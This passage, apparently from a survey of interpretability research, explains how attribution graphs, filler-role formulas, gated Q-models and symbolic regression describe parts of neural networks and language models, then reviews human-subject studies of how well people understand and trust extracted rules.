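The rules that combine a language model's units are harder to find than those in the networks covered so far, because the connections between the parts of a Transformer change with the input.

A Transformer keeps a vector for each token, and each layer adds its results to these vectors. A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small feedforward network, called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then processes each token's vector separately. The language-model units discussed in the previous section belong to the MLPs.

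Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens from their current vectors, then converts each token's scores into shares that add up to 1. If a token's scores for two earlier tokens are 2 and 0, it receives 88% of its information from the first and 12% from the second. Another sentence might reverse the scores, and therefore the shares. A rule about a unit in a feedforward network can rely on weights that are the same for every input, but a rule for a Transformer also has to state when each connection is strong.

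Language models are also hard to describe symbolically because they are so large. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, has 250,880 MLP units (8,960 in each of its 28 layers), and larger models have millions. Researchers therefore summarize one part of a model, or its behaviour on a single prompt or a narrow task.

### Replacement tests and interventions

A symbolic description of one part of a model doesn't produce final answers to compare with the model's, so researchers can use a replacement test instead. They compute the part's output from the description, pass it to the rest of the model, and measure how much the final output changes.

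Like a fidelity score, the result of replacing part of a model with a description needs a baseline, such as the model's accuracy with that part deleted. If replacement lowers accuracy from 90% to 89% and deletion lowers it to 88%, the description has preserved only half of what the part contributed, even though replacement lowered accuracy by just one percentage point.

A replacement can also succeed when its steps differ from the model's, as the two small networks in the first section illustrate. Researchers therefore also use interventions, in which they alter one element inside the model and check whether the output changes as the description predicts. If a description identifies the component that marks a subject as plural, switching that component to singular should change "are" to "is" and leave the other words unchanged.

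### How to compute an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that traces how a language model arrives at one output on one prompt. The method produces an attribution graph, whose nodes are mostly sparse features learned by a second network called a transcoder.

A transcoder takes an MLP's input and approximates its output. It computes many features, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and adds up the contributions of the active ones. Researchers hope that each feature represents one thing, even where the model's own units do not. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary sparse autoencoder only reconstructs a set of activations, whereas a transcoder reproduces the step from input to output and can therefore replace the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features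 can contribute to later layers as well as their own, on an 18-layer model.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the prompt through the model, and record the attention shares and each MLP's output.
2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder plus an error term, which is the difference between the MLP's actual output and the transcoder's approximation.
3. Freeze the attention shares and the factors that rescale the vectors at their recorded values, so that every route between two features becomes linear.
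4. Compute the direct effect of each input token, active feature and error term on each later feature and on the output.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with the least influence.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the calculation for the fourth step. If feature s writes the vector d and feature t reads the vector e, then

effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (d · Je),

where J describes the frozen route between them. For example, let s have an activation of 2 and write (1, 0.5), and let t read (0.6, 0.8). If both features belong to the same token and nothing lies between them, the effect is 2 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 2. If t belongs to a later token, and attention passes on 88% of the first token's vector without otherwise changing it, the effect is 1.76.

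Pruning involves arbitrary cutoffs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* computes effects for only the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs need too much memory. Even a graph of that size is unreadable. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the output, and the edges that account for 95% of the total edge effect.

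### What the graph leaves unexplained

The error terms make the modified model match the original exactly on the chosen prompt. This match would hold even if every feature were zero and the error terms made up the MLPs' entire output, so it is not evidence that the transcoders are good.

It is important to measure how much influence comes from the error terms. Suppose feature t has a total input of 3, of which 1.76 comes from s, 0.44 from another feature and 0.8 from error terms. The graph then accounts for 73% of the input. Error terms have no incoming edges, so the graph shows that the other 27% goes to t but not what produced it. The error terms are also specific to this prompt, so the original model has to be run again before the modified one can predict what happens on another prompt.

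A second gap is that a graph built with frozen attention doesn't explain the attention pattern itself. In "the key didn't fit the lock because it was bent", the graph might show information moving from "key" to "it", but not why attention connected "it" to "key" instead of "lock". This omission matters because attention's dependence on the input is much of what makes Transformers difficult to summarize.

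Pruning causes a third problem. A cutoff of 80% excludes the features responsible for the other 20% of the measured effect, and many small effects can matter together, as small weights did in the older DNA networks.

Anthropic, which developed the method, acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of its Claude models' computation, even on short, simple prompts. Some of the mechanisms it finds may also be artifacts of the tools. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announces code for producing the graphs on open models and says the graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps a model took.

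### From a graph to a readable summary

Even a pruned graph usually needs simplifying, so researchers group similar nodes into "supernodes" and label each group. Different people could group the same nodes differently. For example, if a model completes "the opposite of hot is" with "cold", its graph might contain one feature each for weather, cooking temperatures and spicy food. Someone who merges all three under "hot" gets the simple rule that "hot" plus "opposite" gives "cold", while someone who keeps the spicy-food feature separate may find that it pushes the model towards "mild".

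Merging can also hide strong effects that cancel out. If one feature adds 3 to the score for "cold" and another subtracts 2.5, a supernode containing both adds only 0.5 and looks unimportant. On another prompt, only one of the features might be active, and the supernode would then have a much larger effect.

In the work on vision-language models, which studied Gemma-3-4b, human experts derived the final circuit from each graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes clustering features automatically to reduce this labour. *ADAG* (2026) automates both the grouping and the descriptions. It uses the model's own MLP units as nodes, so its graphs don't need error terms for transcoders, but they still omit units whose attribution falls below a threshold. MLP units are a natural choice of node if, as Cammarata argues, most of them have one main function.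 Automation makes the grouping repeatable, but someone still has to choose the similarity measure and how finely to divide the nodes.

An intervention can test whether a grouping is useful. With *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library, researchers can set features to any value and observe the output. The summary passes this test if turning off the "hot" group prevents the model from writing "cold" and turning off an unrelated group does not. According to the paper on probe prompting, Hanna and Ameisen used a similar test when they studied whether models plan rhymes in advance, requiring that a feature predict the word before the model wrote it and causally affect the word.

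An attribution graph explains a model's output on a single input, as do the AND-OR interactions described in the section on theory. A rule such as "'hot' plus 'opposite' gives 'cold'" becomes a general summary only if the same features and connections recur on other prompts.

### Binding symbols to roles

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) instead look for one formula that describes a model's vectors across many inputs.

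The formula has to preserve order. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding a vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. McCoy and colleagues test whether networks avoid this by binding each symbol, or filler, to a role such as "subject". Their formula is

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where each f is a filler's vector and each r is the vector of its role. The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and puts the results in a table. W and b convert the combined table into a vector of the length the network uses.

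For example, let "cats" be (1, 0) and "dogs" be (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 2) and the object role be (3, 1). If we ignore the verb, "cats chase dogs" gives a table with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). "Dogs chase cats" gives the same rows in the opposite order. Without the roles, both sentences would give (1, 1).

Researchers first specify the possible roles. A program called DISCOVER then adjusts the vectors, W and b until the formula's results match the network's own vectors as closely as possible. McCoy and colleagues then feed the formula's results into the rest of the network to test whether they can replace the network's own vectors.

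The first experiments used small networks that copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. The most successful roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list. Average accuracy after replacement was at least 97.3% in all 12 combinations of network type and task. Roles based on neighbouring letters did worse, although there were 729 of them and only 21 positional roles, so the good results don't come simply from having more vectors to adjust.

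McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models with 1.5 billion to 27 billion parameters. To test whether a model's vector for a full stop contains the preceding sentence, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. For sentences with varied syntax, the decoder reconstructed 71% exactly from the middle-layer vectors of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 96% from the formula's approximations of those vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model contains a noisy version of the structure, which the formula reproduces without the noise.

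That explanation is plausible, but it means the formula is an idealization, as MofN's rules for DNA were. McCoy and colleagues also point out that the decoder can't show whether the language model itself uses this structure.

### The tests on GPT-OSS

They addressed this problem by replacing vectors inside GPT-OSS-20b and letting the model write its own answers. The six tasks were to evaluate expressions such as "7 + −6 * 3", choose a valid conclusion from two premises, predict the output of short Python programs, and rewrite English sentences in three ways (as passives, in the present tense and as questions).

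For each task, McCoy and colleagues replaced the input's vectors at all 25 layers, leaving only fixed template text unchanged. The largest drop in average accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, on arithmetic. The replacements required roles designed for each task, such as "adjective modifying the object". Each token's vector also had to include all the preceding tokens, with roles that depended on both positions. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "The" contains one filler-role pair and the vector for "poet" contains five, making 15 for the sentence at each layer. A 20-token sentence has 210. The formula is short, but the list of pairs it produces for an input grows with the square of the input's length.

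McCoy and colleagues report accuracy rather than fidelity, which makes little difference when the original model is nearly always right. On four tasks, the original was more than 96% accurate, so it and the version with replaced vectors must agree on at least 89% of questions. On the logic task, the original was only 76% accurate. Even if the two versions were equally accurate, they could disagree on 48% of those questions by making mistakes on different ones.

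Interventions provide more specific evidence. To change a filler, the researchers subtract the formula's contribution for the old filler in its role and add the contribution for the new one. In the expression "−2 + 3 * −4", changing 3 to 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. These edits worked 97.8% of the time.

They can also move a word without changing it. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtract "polite" as an adjective for the object and add it as an adjective for the subject. The model should then respond as if the economists were polite. This worked in 98.0% of cases, compared with 95.8% for moving relative clauses and 89.2% for prepositional phrases. The average success rate across 31 types of edit on the six tasks was 90.3%.

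When the researchers edited only the vectors of the words involved, changing fillers still worked almost as well, but changing roles worked much less well. Information about structure is therefore spread over many tokens, which makes it hard to find by examining one token or unit at a time.

To check whether the formula had merely memorized every filler-role pair, they also withheld some pairs while fitting it, then tested it on inputs that contained them. Without a systematic way to combine fillers with roles, a formula given three new pairs can do no better than assign the three fillers to the three empty roles at random, which succeeds one time in six. The formula did much better than such guessing on five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. Arithmetic was the exception, so the evidence for reusable roles is weakest there.

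### Representations and the computation on them

A list of fillers and roles describes the information a model holds, but not how the model uses it. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks compute tensor products, and they leave it to future work to explain how networks produce these vectors and how later parts of the network use them.

Arithmetic illustrates the gap. The formula adds separate terms for 3 and −4, and in general such a sum can't contain a separate term for their product, −12. Since GPT-OSS still gives the right answer after the replacement, it must be able to multiply the numbers after reading the expression, in a part of the model that the formula doesn't replace. The same formula could describe the input both in a model that multiplies step by step and in one that looks up the answer in a memorized table.

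For the language tasks, the formula also depends on the researchers' own parsing program to identify each word's role. GPT-OSS has to identify these roles without that program, and the formula doesn't describe how. The formula is best understood as a summary of what passes along a pathway, with evidence that later steps use it. A symbolic pathway summary would also need rules for those steps.

### A number-naming model with 13 gates

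*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* tries to describe the steps themselves, but in a far smaller network. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat trained a three-layer Transformer with 29,196 parameters to turn digits into English number names, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". The training set contained 300 numbers of up to six digits.

They assume that a network learns reusable computations one at a time, in sudden steps, and that each computation is either needed for a prediction or not. To find these computations, they saved copies of the network during training and measured how much each stage of training helped each prediction through each layer. They treated each group of predictions that improved at the same times as a candidate computation, and kept the 13 candidates that each explained at least 3% of the variation in their layer.

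They then built the Q-model from the first section, a second network with one gate for each candidate. Each gate controls three "writers", for a total of 39, and each writer adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the result. They trained the Q-model to reproduce the original network's changes layer by layer.

Discretisation loses information even before this step. On held-out predictions, the on-off groups explain 45% to 53% of the variation in training progress, depending on the layer, while the same number of components without the on-off restriction explains 75% to 79%. These percentages describe the training history, not the final network's answers.

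The Q-model has 10,432 parameters, about a third as many as the original. Given the correct preceding words, the two networks choose the same next word 84.7% of the time. Complete number names are harder because one wrong word makes the whole name wrong. The original network gets 70.3% of held-out names exactly right, and the Q-model gets 45.7%.

To label the gates and writers, the researchers tried simple properties of the task, such as "the previous word is 'hundred'", alone and in pairs. They chose the best label for each part on one set of predictions and tested it on another. They measured each label by its F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect label and lower if the label applies when the part is inactive or fails to apply when it is active. Twenty-three of the 39 writers and 6 of the 13 gates scored at least 0.7.

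A score of 0.7 is a fairly low standard, because a label that always applied would score about 0.62 for an average writer. Scoring covers only predictions where the writer's gate is on. On average, a prediction has 4.66 gates on, which make 14 writers available, and 6.21 of those are active. The average writer is therefore active about 44% of the time when its gate is on. Some labels score much higher, such as "after hundred", which scores 0.83 and belongs to a writer that helps to produce "forty" in the trace for 346. Other labels are awkward, such as "unit lexeme or 5-digit input" for a gate.

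The Q-model has no part that reliably writes zeros inside a number, as in 3002. The original network also makes its largest errors on such numbers, so the Q-model may lack this part because the original never learned to handle these zeros. The researchers caution that the original could instead handle them using many parts together.

Deleting the four connections that carry messages between gates lowers the Q-model's accuracy by 8 percentage points, so the Q-model uses them, but the original network may not have corresponding connections. The researchers say that the graph is not a unique circuit of the original network. They still need to check whether the same units appear in different training runs, and whether interventions on the Q-model reflect mechanisms in the original. Until then, the 13 gates are one possible decomposition of the original network's behaviour, even though its training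 history helped to define them.

### Equations in place of layers

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) replaces parts of networks with equations. The software uses symbolic regression, which searches for formulas that fit a set of inputs and outputs. The search starts with simple expressions, changes and recombines them at random, and keeps those that are accurate for their length.

Symbolic descriptions work best when a network component has few inputs and one clear function. Tan and colleagues recovered force laws from networks trained on moving particles, but the design of those networks forced one component to learn the interaction between each pair of particles. They note that without such constraints, a network may spread one function over several components, leaving no single component with a meaningful equation.

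They also applied the method to the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each layer has 1,536 inputs and 1,536 outputs, far too many for the search, so they first compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8. They used principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of activations that vary most. Each layer then needs only eight equations, with up to 32 variables each.

They measured the damage by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. The original model has a perplexity of 10.79, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. The table gives the increase in perplexity after each of three changes: replacing layers with equations, compressing the inputs and outputs while keeping the MLPs, and removing the MLPs' contribution.

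| Layers changed | Equations | Compression only | Layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

Replacing one layer with equations raises perplexity only to 11.24. Removing that layer entirely raises it only slightly more, so the equations prevent just 21% of the increase caused by removal. They prevent 33% for four layers and 52% for ten, though with ten layers replaced, perplexity nearly triples to 30.52. The equations capture some of what the layers do, but perplexity stays low in the one-layer case mostly because that layer has little effect on the output.

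Tan and colleagues attribute most of the loss to compression because the first two columns are so similar when few layers change. That doesn't explain the rest of the table. With ten layers changed, the equations cause a third as much loss as the compressed layers, which they could hardly do if they simply copied those layers. The equations must produce different outputs from the layers they are meant to describe, and these differences happen to help.

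The choice of layers also favours the method, since Tan and colleagues began with the ones least harmful to replace. Replacing only the model's second layer raised perplexity on the validation data by about 1,982, while compression alone raised it by 4.8, so the equations clearly caused most of the increase.

Each replaced layer has about 41 million weights. The equations and the roughly 61,000 numbers used for compression take up far less space, and replacing seven layers made the model 18.7% faster. But each variable in the equations is an unnamed mixture of up to 1,536 activations, so the equations are more useful for saving computation than for explaining the layer.

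In another experiment, they ignored the internal layers and fitted formulas to arithmetic answers from Llama-3.2-1B, another small model. For the product of two three-digit numbers, x₀ and x₁, the selected formula was

x₀x₁ + x₁/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀).

The search also found the correct formula, x₀x₁, but the longer one scored better. Tan and colleagues interpret the extra term as a systematic error in the model's arithmetic. However, the term adds about 11 to 100 × 200 and subtracts about 16 from 101 × 200. Such erratic corrections look more like a fit to scattered mistakes than a description of how the model multiplies. We could take the sine term seriously only if the formula also predicted the model's errors on new pairs of numbers.

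### How much each description covers

The results differ in what they measure, so the last column of this table doesn't give a ranking.

| Description | Model | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs (Ameisen and colleagues) | An 18-layer model; later Claude and open models | One prompt at a time | A fraction of the computation, according to Anthropic |
| Fillers and roles (McCoy and colleagues) | GPT-OSS-20b, about 20 billion parameters | Input vectors on six narrow tasks | Accuracy falls by at most 2.36 percentage points |
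| Gates and writers (*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*) | 29,196 parameters | Naming numbers of up to six digits | 84.7% of next words match |
| Equations (Tan and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 1.5 billion parameters | 1 to 10 of 28 MLP layers, on general text | Perplexity rises from 10.79 to between 11.24 and 30.52 |

Only the Q-model replaces a whole network, but Qwen2.5-1.5B has about 50,000 times as many parameters as that network. The equations are tested on the broadest range of inputs, ordinary text, but replacing one layer reduces the model's memory use by only 2.7% and leaves attention unchanged. McCoy and colleagues preserve the most behaviour in a large model, but their inputs are generated from fixed patterns and the original network still produces the answers.

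McCoy and colleagues also provide some evidence that the length of the readable part of a description depends on the task and not on the number of weights, as it did with the state machines for the Tomita languages. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the same three roles, subject, verb and object, were enough for perfect reconstruction in all seven language models, from GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters to Gemma-3-27b with 27 billion. The table W gets larger because bigger models use longer vectors, but the list of roles stays the same. This result covers only how the models store a simple sentence, and nobody has shown that rules for what they do with it would stay equally short.

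## Studies of whether people can use extracted rules

Researchers prefer short rule sets because they expect people to understand them better, but they rarely test this with readers. The 2026 paper *NeuroRule* (which evolves rule sets, unlike the older clustering method of the same name) describes its more concise rule sets as "more explainable". This is plausible, but length is only a proxy for comprehension. For example, "age above 60" and "0.4 × age − 1.3 × blood pressure above 2" are both single conditions, but the second is much harder to apply.

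The evidence on model size also conflicts. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) cites experiments in which larger models were harder to use, but also one by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) in which people judged larger models more interpretable. The small models in that experiment may not have matched what the participants already knew. People have trouble accepting a rule that omits a factor everyone considers important, even if the rule is easy to read.

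### What a direct test measures

The most common direct test is simulation, in which people receive the rules and an input and predict the output. In a verification task, they check whether a given output follows from the rules. In a counterfactual task, they decide whether changing one input would change the output. Researchers can also ask people to spot the model's errors, but this requires knowledge of the subject as well as the rules. For each task, researchers can record accuracy, time and confidence.

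*Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) turns simulation time into a score that a program can use to choose between models. For each input,

score = maximum time − average time people take to predict the model's output,

or zero if the average exceeds the maximum. With a maximum of 60 seconds, a model that people simulate in 20 seconds scores 40, and one that takes 45 seconds scores 15. The formula includes only time, so accuracy needs a separate check.

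Results can also depend on whether researchers score people's answers against the extracted rules or against the network. Suppose a short rule set has 80% fidelity and readers apply it correctly 98% of the time, while a longer one has 95% fidelity and readers apply it correctly 85% of the time. If there are two possible outputs and the errors are independent, readers predict the network correctly in 78.8% of cases with the short set and 81.5% with the long one. A test scored against the rules would favour the short set, even though the long one helps readers predict the network better.

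### Tables, trees and text

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, tested inexperienced users on credit-scoring models presented as decision tables, trees or rules. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the output for each. The users preferred the tables and answered more accurately with them than with the other forms. Larger models led to less accurate, slower and less confident answers, though the link with size was weaker in parts of the study. The researchers proposed that a model stops being useful above some level of complexity.

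The advantage of tables may depend on the task, since Subramanian and colleagues (1992) found that users preferred trees to tables in games. Hayete and Bienkowska (2004) found a preference for trees without oblique splits. This is a further problem for exact conversion of ReLU networks to trees, because almost all the splits in the resulting trees are oblique.

*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) compared trees, programs and text as explanations of an agent's decisions. The 231 participants, recruited online, predicted the decisions best with trees. Trees raised their scores by 2.5 points over a text baseline and programs by 1.4, with a standard error of about 0.6 for each. People with more computer science experience preferred trees and programs more strongly. The policies came from decision trees that the researchers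 trained directly, so the explanations did not have to approximate a separate network.

*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) also tested rules learned from data. The researchers sent a survey to 70 undergraduates, who used rule sets from several methods to make predictions. Students took less than half as long with the paper's method, which allows several values in one condition, as with two older methods, and their accuracy was among the highest. But each student predicted only two cases per model, and the researchers had chosen the data set that gave the smallest models.

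### Which kinds of complexity slow readers

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote their rule sets by hand so that they could change one property at a time. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so no participant had prior knowledge of the subject. They ran six experiments, three with foods and three with medicines, and recruited 150 people online for each. They analysed only the 367 of the 900 participants who had answered a full set of three practice questions correctly.

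One pair of experiments varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each output (2 or 5). The second pair varied the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5) and whether the rules named them. For example, a rule set can define "fed up" as "windy and tired" and then state "if fed up or snowing, then grains", or it can leave the concept unnamed and state "if (windy and tired) or snowing, then grains". The third pair varied how many times each condition appeared.

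The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for people who answered correctly.

| Change | Medicines | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more appearance of each condition | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Counterfactual question instead of simulation (size experiments) | +21.0 | +13.7 |

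A new concept slowed readers about as much as five or six extra lines. The effect of repeating conditions was small and not statistically significant. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), a forerunner of this study, had found the same pattern. The evidence on the effect of size is less consistent. According to the text of the 2019 paper, lines and output terms had a significant effect only for foods, but the p-values in its table are much lower for medicines, so either the text or the table probably has the labels reversed.

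The comparison between concepts and lines is not entirely even, because readers could skip a line that didn't apply, but Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that readers needed every new concept to answer. Part of the extra six seconds therefore reflects extra reasoning, which a longer rule set doesn't always require.

None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think the effects appeared in response time instead because participants had been told to put accuracy before speed. In their pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply when people had to answer quickly. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the size experiments, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high for counterfactual questions as for simulation questions. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use rules to find out what would change a network's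 decision.

The result for named concepts matters for writing decompositional rules, because a hidden unit that keeps its name is a new concept for the reader. Lage and colleagues had expected names to help, but people were faster when the concepts were written out. This seems to favour substituting the hidden units' rules until only inputs remain, but the experiment used at most five concepts, so writing them out added little text. In an earlier example, substitution turned 13 short rules into 64. If each extra line adds about a second, those 51 lines would add close to a minute, far more than the 8 to 13 seconds saved. Names that people already understand may also work better. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster.

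### Tests with explanations of trained networks

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, tested trees extracted from neural networks. They modified TREPAN to use an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a field and how they relate. For example, an ontology for loans might state that a loan applicant is a person who has applied for a loan. The new version, TREPAN Reloaded, favors features linked to more general concepts when it chooses a question for the tree.

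Confalonieri and colleagues ran an online study in which people used trees about finance and medicine in four tasks. They measured response time, accuracy, confidence, perceived ease and the similarity of free-text answers. They found the new trees significantly more understandable throughout, with little loss of fidelity. Two trees can therefore match a network about equally well but differ in how easily people can use them.

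The study compared two kinds of extracted tree, so it doesn't establish how much either one helps people understand the network. Also, if a network relies on an obscure measurement that usually rises and falls with a familiar one, a tree that favors familiar features may split on the familiar one instead. This makes the tree easier to follow but less likely to reveal what the network uses.

*Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) compared two ways of explaining an image network's answers. Both use visual concepts extracted from the network's activations, one in a decision tree and the other in a weighted sum. The researchers concluded from their human experiment that the tree was more interpretable, although people spent a similar amount of time on both, which the researchers suspect was due to the number of classes they used. *CORTEX*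 (2025) describes another test, a questionnaire with closed questions about decision-tree and argument-based explanations of deep networks, which covered three data sets and six groups of participants.

Two studies from 2025 asked people about the vocabulary of an explanation instead of its rules. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes image units with logical combinations of concepts. One hundred participants with proven experience of AI evaluation tasks scored how well these descriptions matched the parts of images that a mask left visible. The paper reports consistent results on two data sets but warns that the visible regions can contain other concepts because of superposition. A low score could therefore mean that the description is wrong or that the unit responds to several things.

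*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used a test that could expose this second problem. Participants saw four highlighted pieces of text, three of which shared a concept, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If a concept mixes unrelated things, its examples look unlike one another and the odd one out is harder to find. This test and the clarity ratings involved 42 people, and a separate simulation test involved 24. These are useful ways to check names, but a reader who understands every name in a rule still has to work out how they combine.

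### How often researchers test with people

*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a systematic review in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, provides the broadest evidence on this question. It covers 273 studies, selected from about 50,000 records and published between January 2017 and June 2025, that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. Of these, 79 extract symbolic descriptions from trained networks, 71 build symbolic knowledge into training and 123 combine neural and symbolic parts in one system.

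Stan and colleagues call studies with human subjects "scarce" in this literature, which is a judgement rather than a percentage. They may also have missed some relevant work, because they searched for papers that combine symbolic methods, neural networks and explanation, and used a filter that favoured leading AI journals and conferences. An experiment with handwritten rules, such as the one by Lage and colleagues, could easily fall outside that search.

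The evaluations also differ too much to combine. Some studies report fidelity or the share of cases covered, and others report rule size, stability or how often a system violates a constraint. The review's tables of applications may give accuracy as the evidence for one system and only a "human-readable" set of reasons for another. Calling the output "human-readable" describes its format and doesn't show whether people can use it. Stan and colleagues recommend user studies, or tests designed around auditors, for high-stakes uses.

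### Trust in readable rules

A reader may trust a rule because it is short and sounds right, even if the network often does something else. For example, the ranges in the COLOSSUS wine rules came from the data, not from the network, so someone could answer every simulation and counterfactual question about the rules correctly and still know almost nothing about how the network classifies wine.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied how people use models that predict housing prices. Lage and colleagues report that in an early version of the work, people predicted the outputs of transparent models more accurately than those of black-box ones. But in the full set of experiments, which had 3,800 participants, people who saw a transparent model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Stan and colleagues attribute this to information overload and to anchoring, the tendency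 to stay close to a number one has already seen. People who can predict a model's output therefore may not be able to judge whether it is right. These results undermine the assumption that a readable model makes its users more critical, but the experiments did not use rules extracted from a network, so they don't measure trust in unfaithful rules.

Evidence that short explanations are the main problem is weaker. Lombrozo (2007) found that people prefer simple, probable explanations, which gives some reason for concern. However, Bussone and colleagues (2015) found that overly detailed explanations from clinical decision-support systems increased trust and led to over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. People might therefore accept a long rule set because it looks thorough, just as they might accept a short one because it looks obvious.

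Kliegr and colleagues (2021) reviewed twenty cognitive biases that can distort how people interpret rules. One is confirmation bias, which could lead a doctor to accept the extracted rules that match medical training and overlook the rest. Fidelity scores can't correct this bias if readers never see them or don't know how to weigh them. Stan and colleagues recommend showing each explanation with its scope and uncertainty. Researchers could test whether this works by giving people rule sets of equal length but different fidelity and measuring whether their trust changes accordingly.

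### Specialists and large models

Most of these experiments involved students or people recruited online, who worked with small models for a few minutes. Lage and colleagues wrote rule sets of at most ten lines plus a few definitions, while ECLAIRE extracted 1,485 rules for MiniBooNE. At one second per rule, a reader would need about 25 minutes to predict a single output. A specialist would instead have a computer find the rules that apply, so the time people take to predict outputs by hand is weak evidence of how well an audit would go.

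An auditor's task also differs from that of the participants in these studies, who received an input and a question about it. An auditor often has to discover which inputs lead to harmful behaviour. The studies also removed much of the uncertainty that an auditor faces. Lage and colleagues supplied a dictionary for their terms, whereas the names of a large model's units may be incomplete or wrong. The questionnaire in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) told participants to rely only on the structure of the models and ignore any conflict with reality. That is a sensible way to isolate comprehension, but noticing such conflicts is a large part of an auditor's job.

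Specialists may use extracted rules better or worse than other people do. They may cope with longer rules and recognise implausible ones, but they also have more prior beliefs, and may accept a plausible rule because it fits them. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* says that descriptions of units are meant for researchers and developers, which limits the pool of suitable participants. An experiment could plant a fault in a large model, give some specialists a symbolic summary and others their usual tools, and compare how many in each group find the fault and how many report faults that aren't there.
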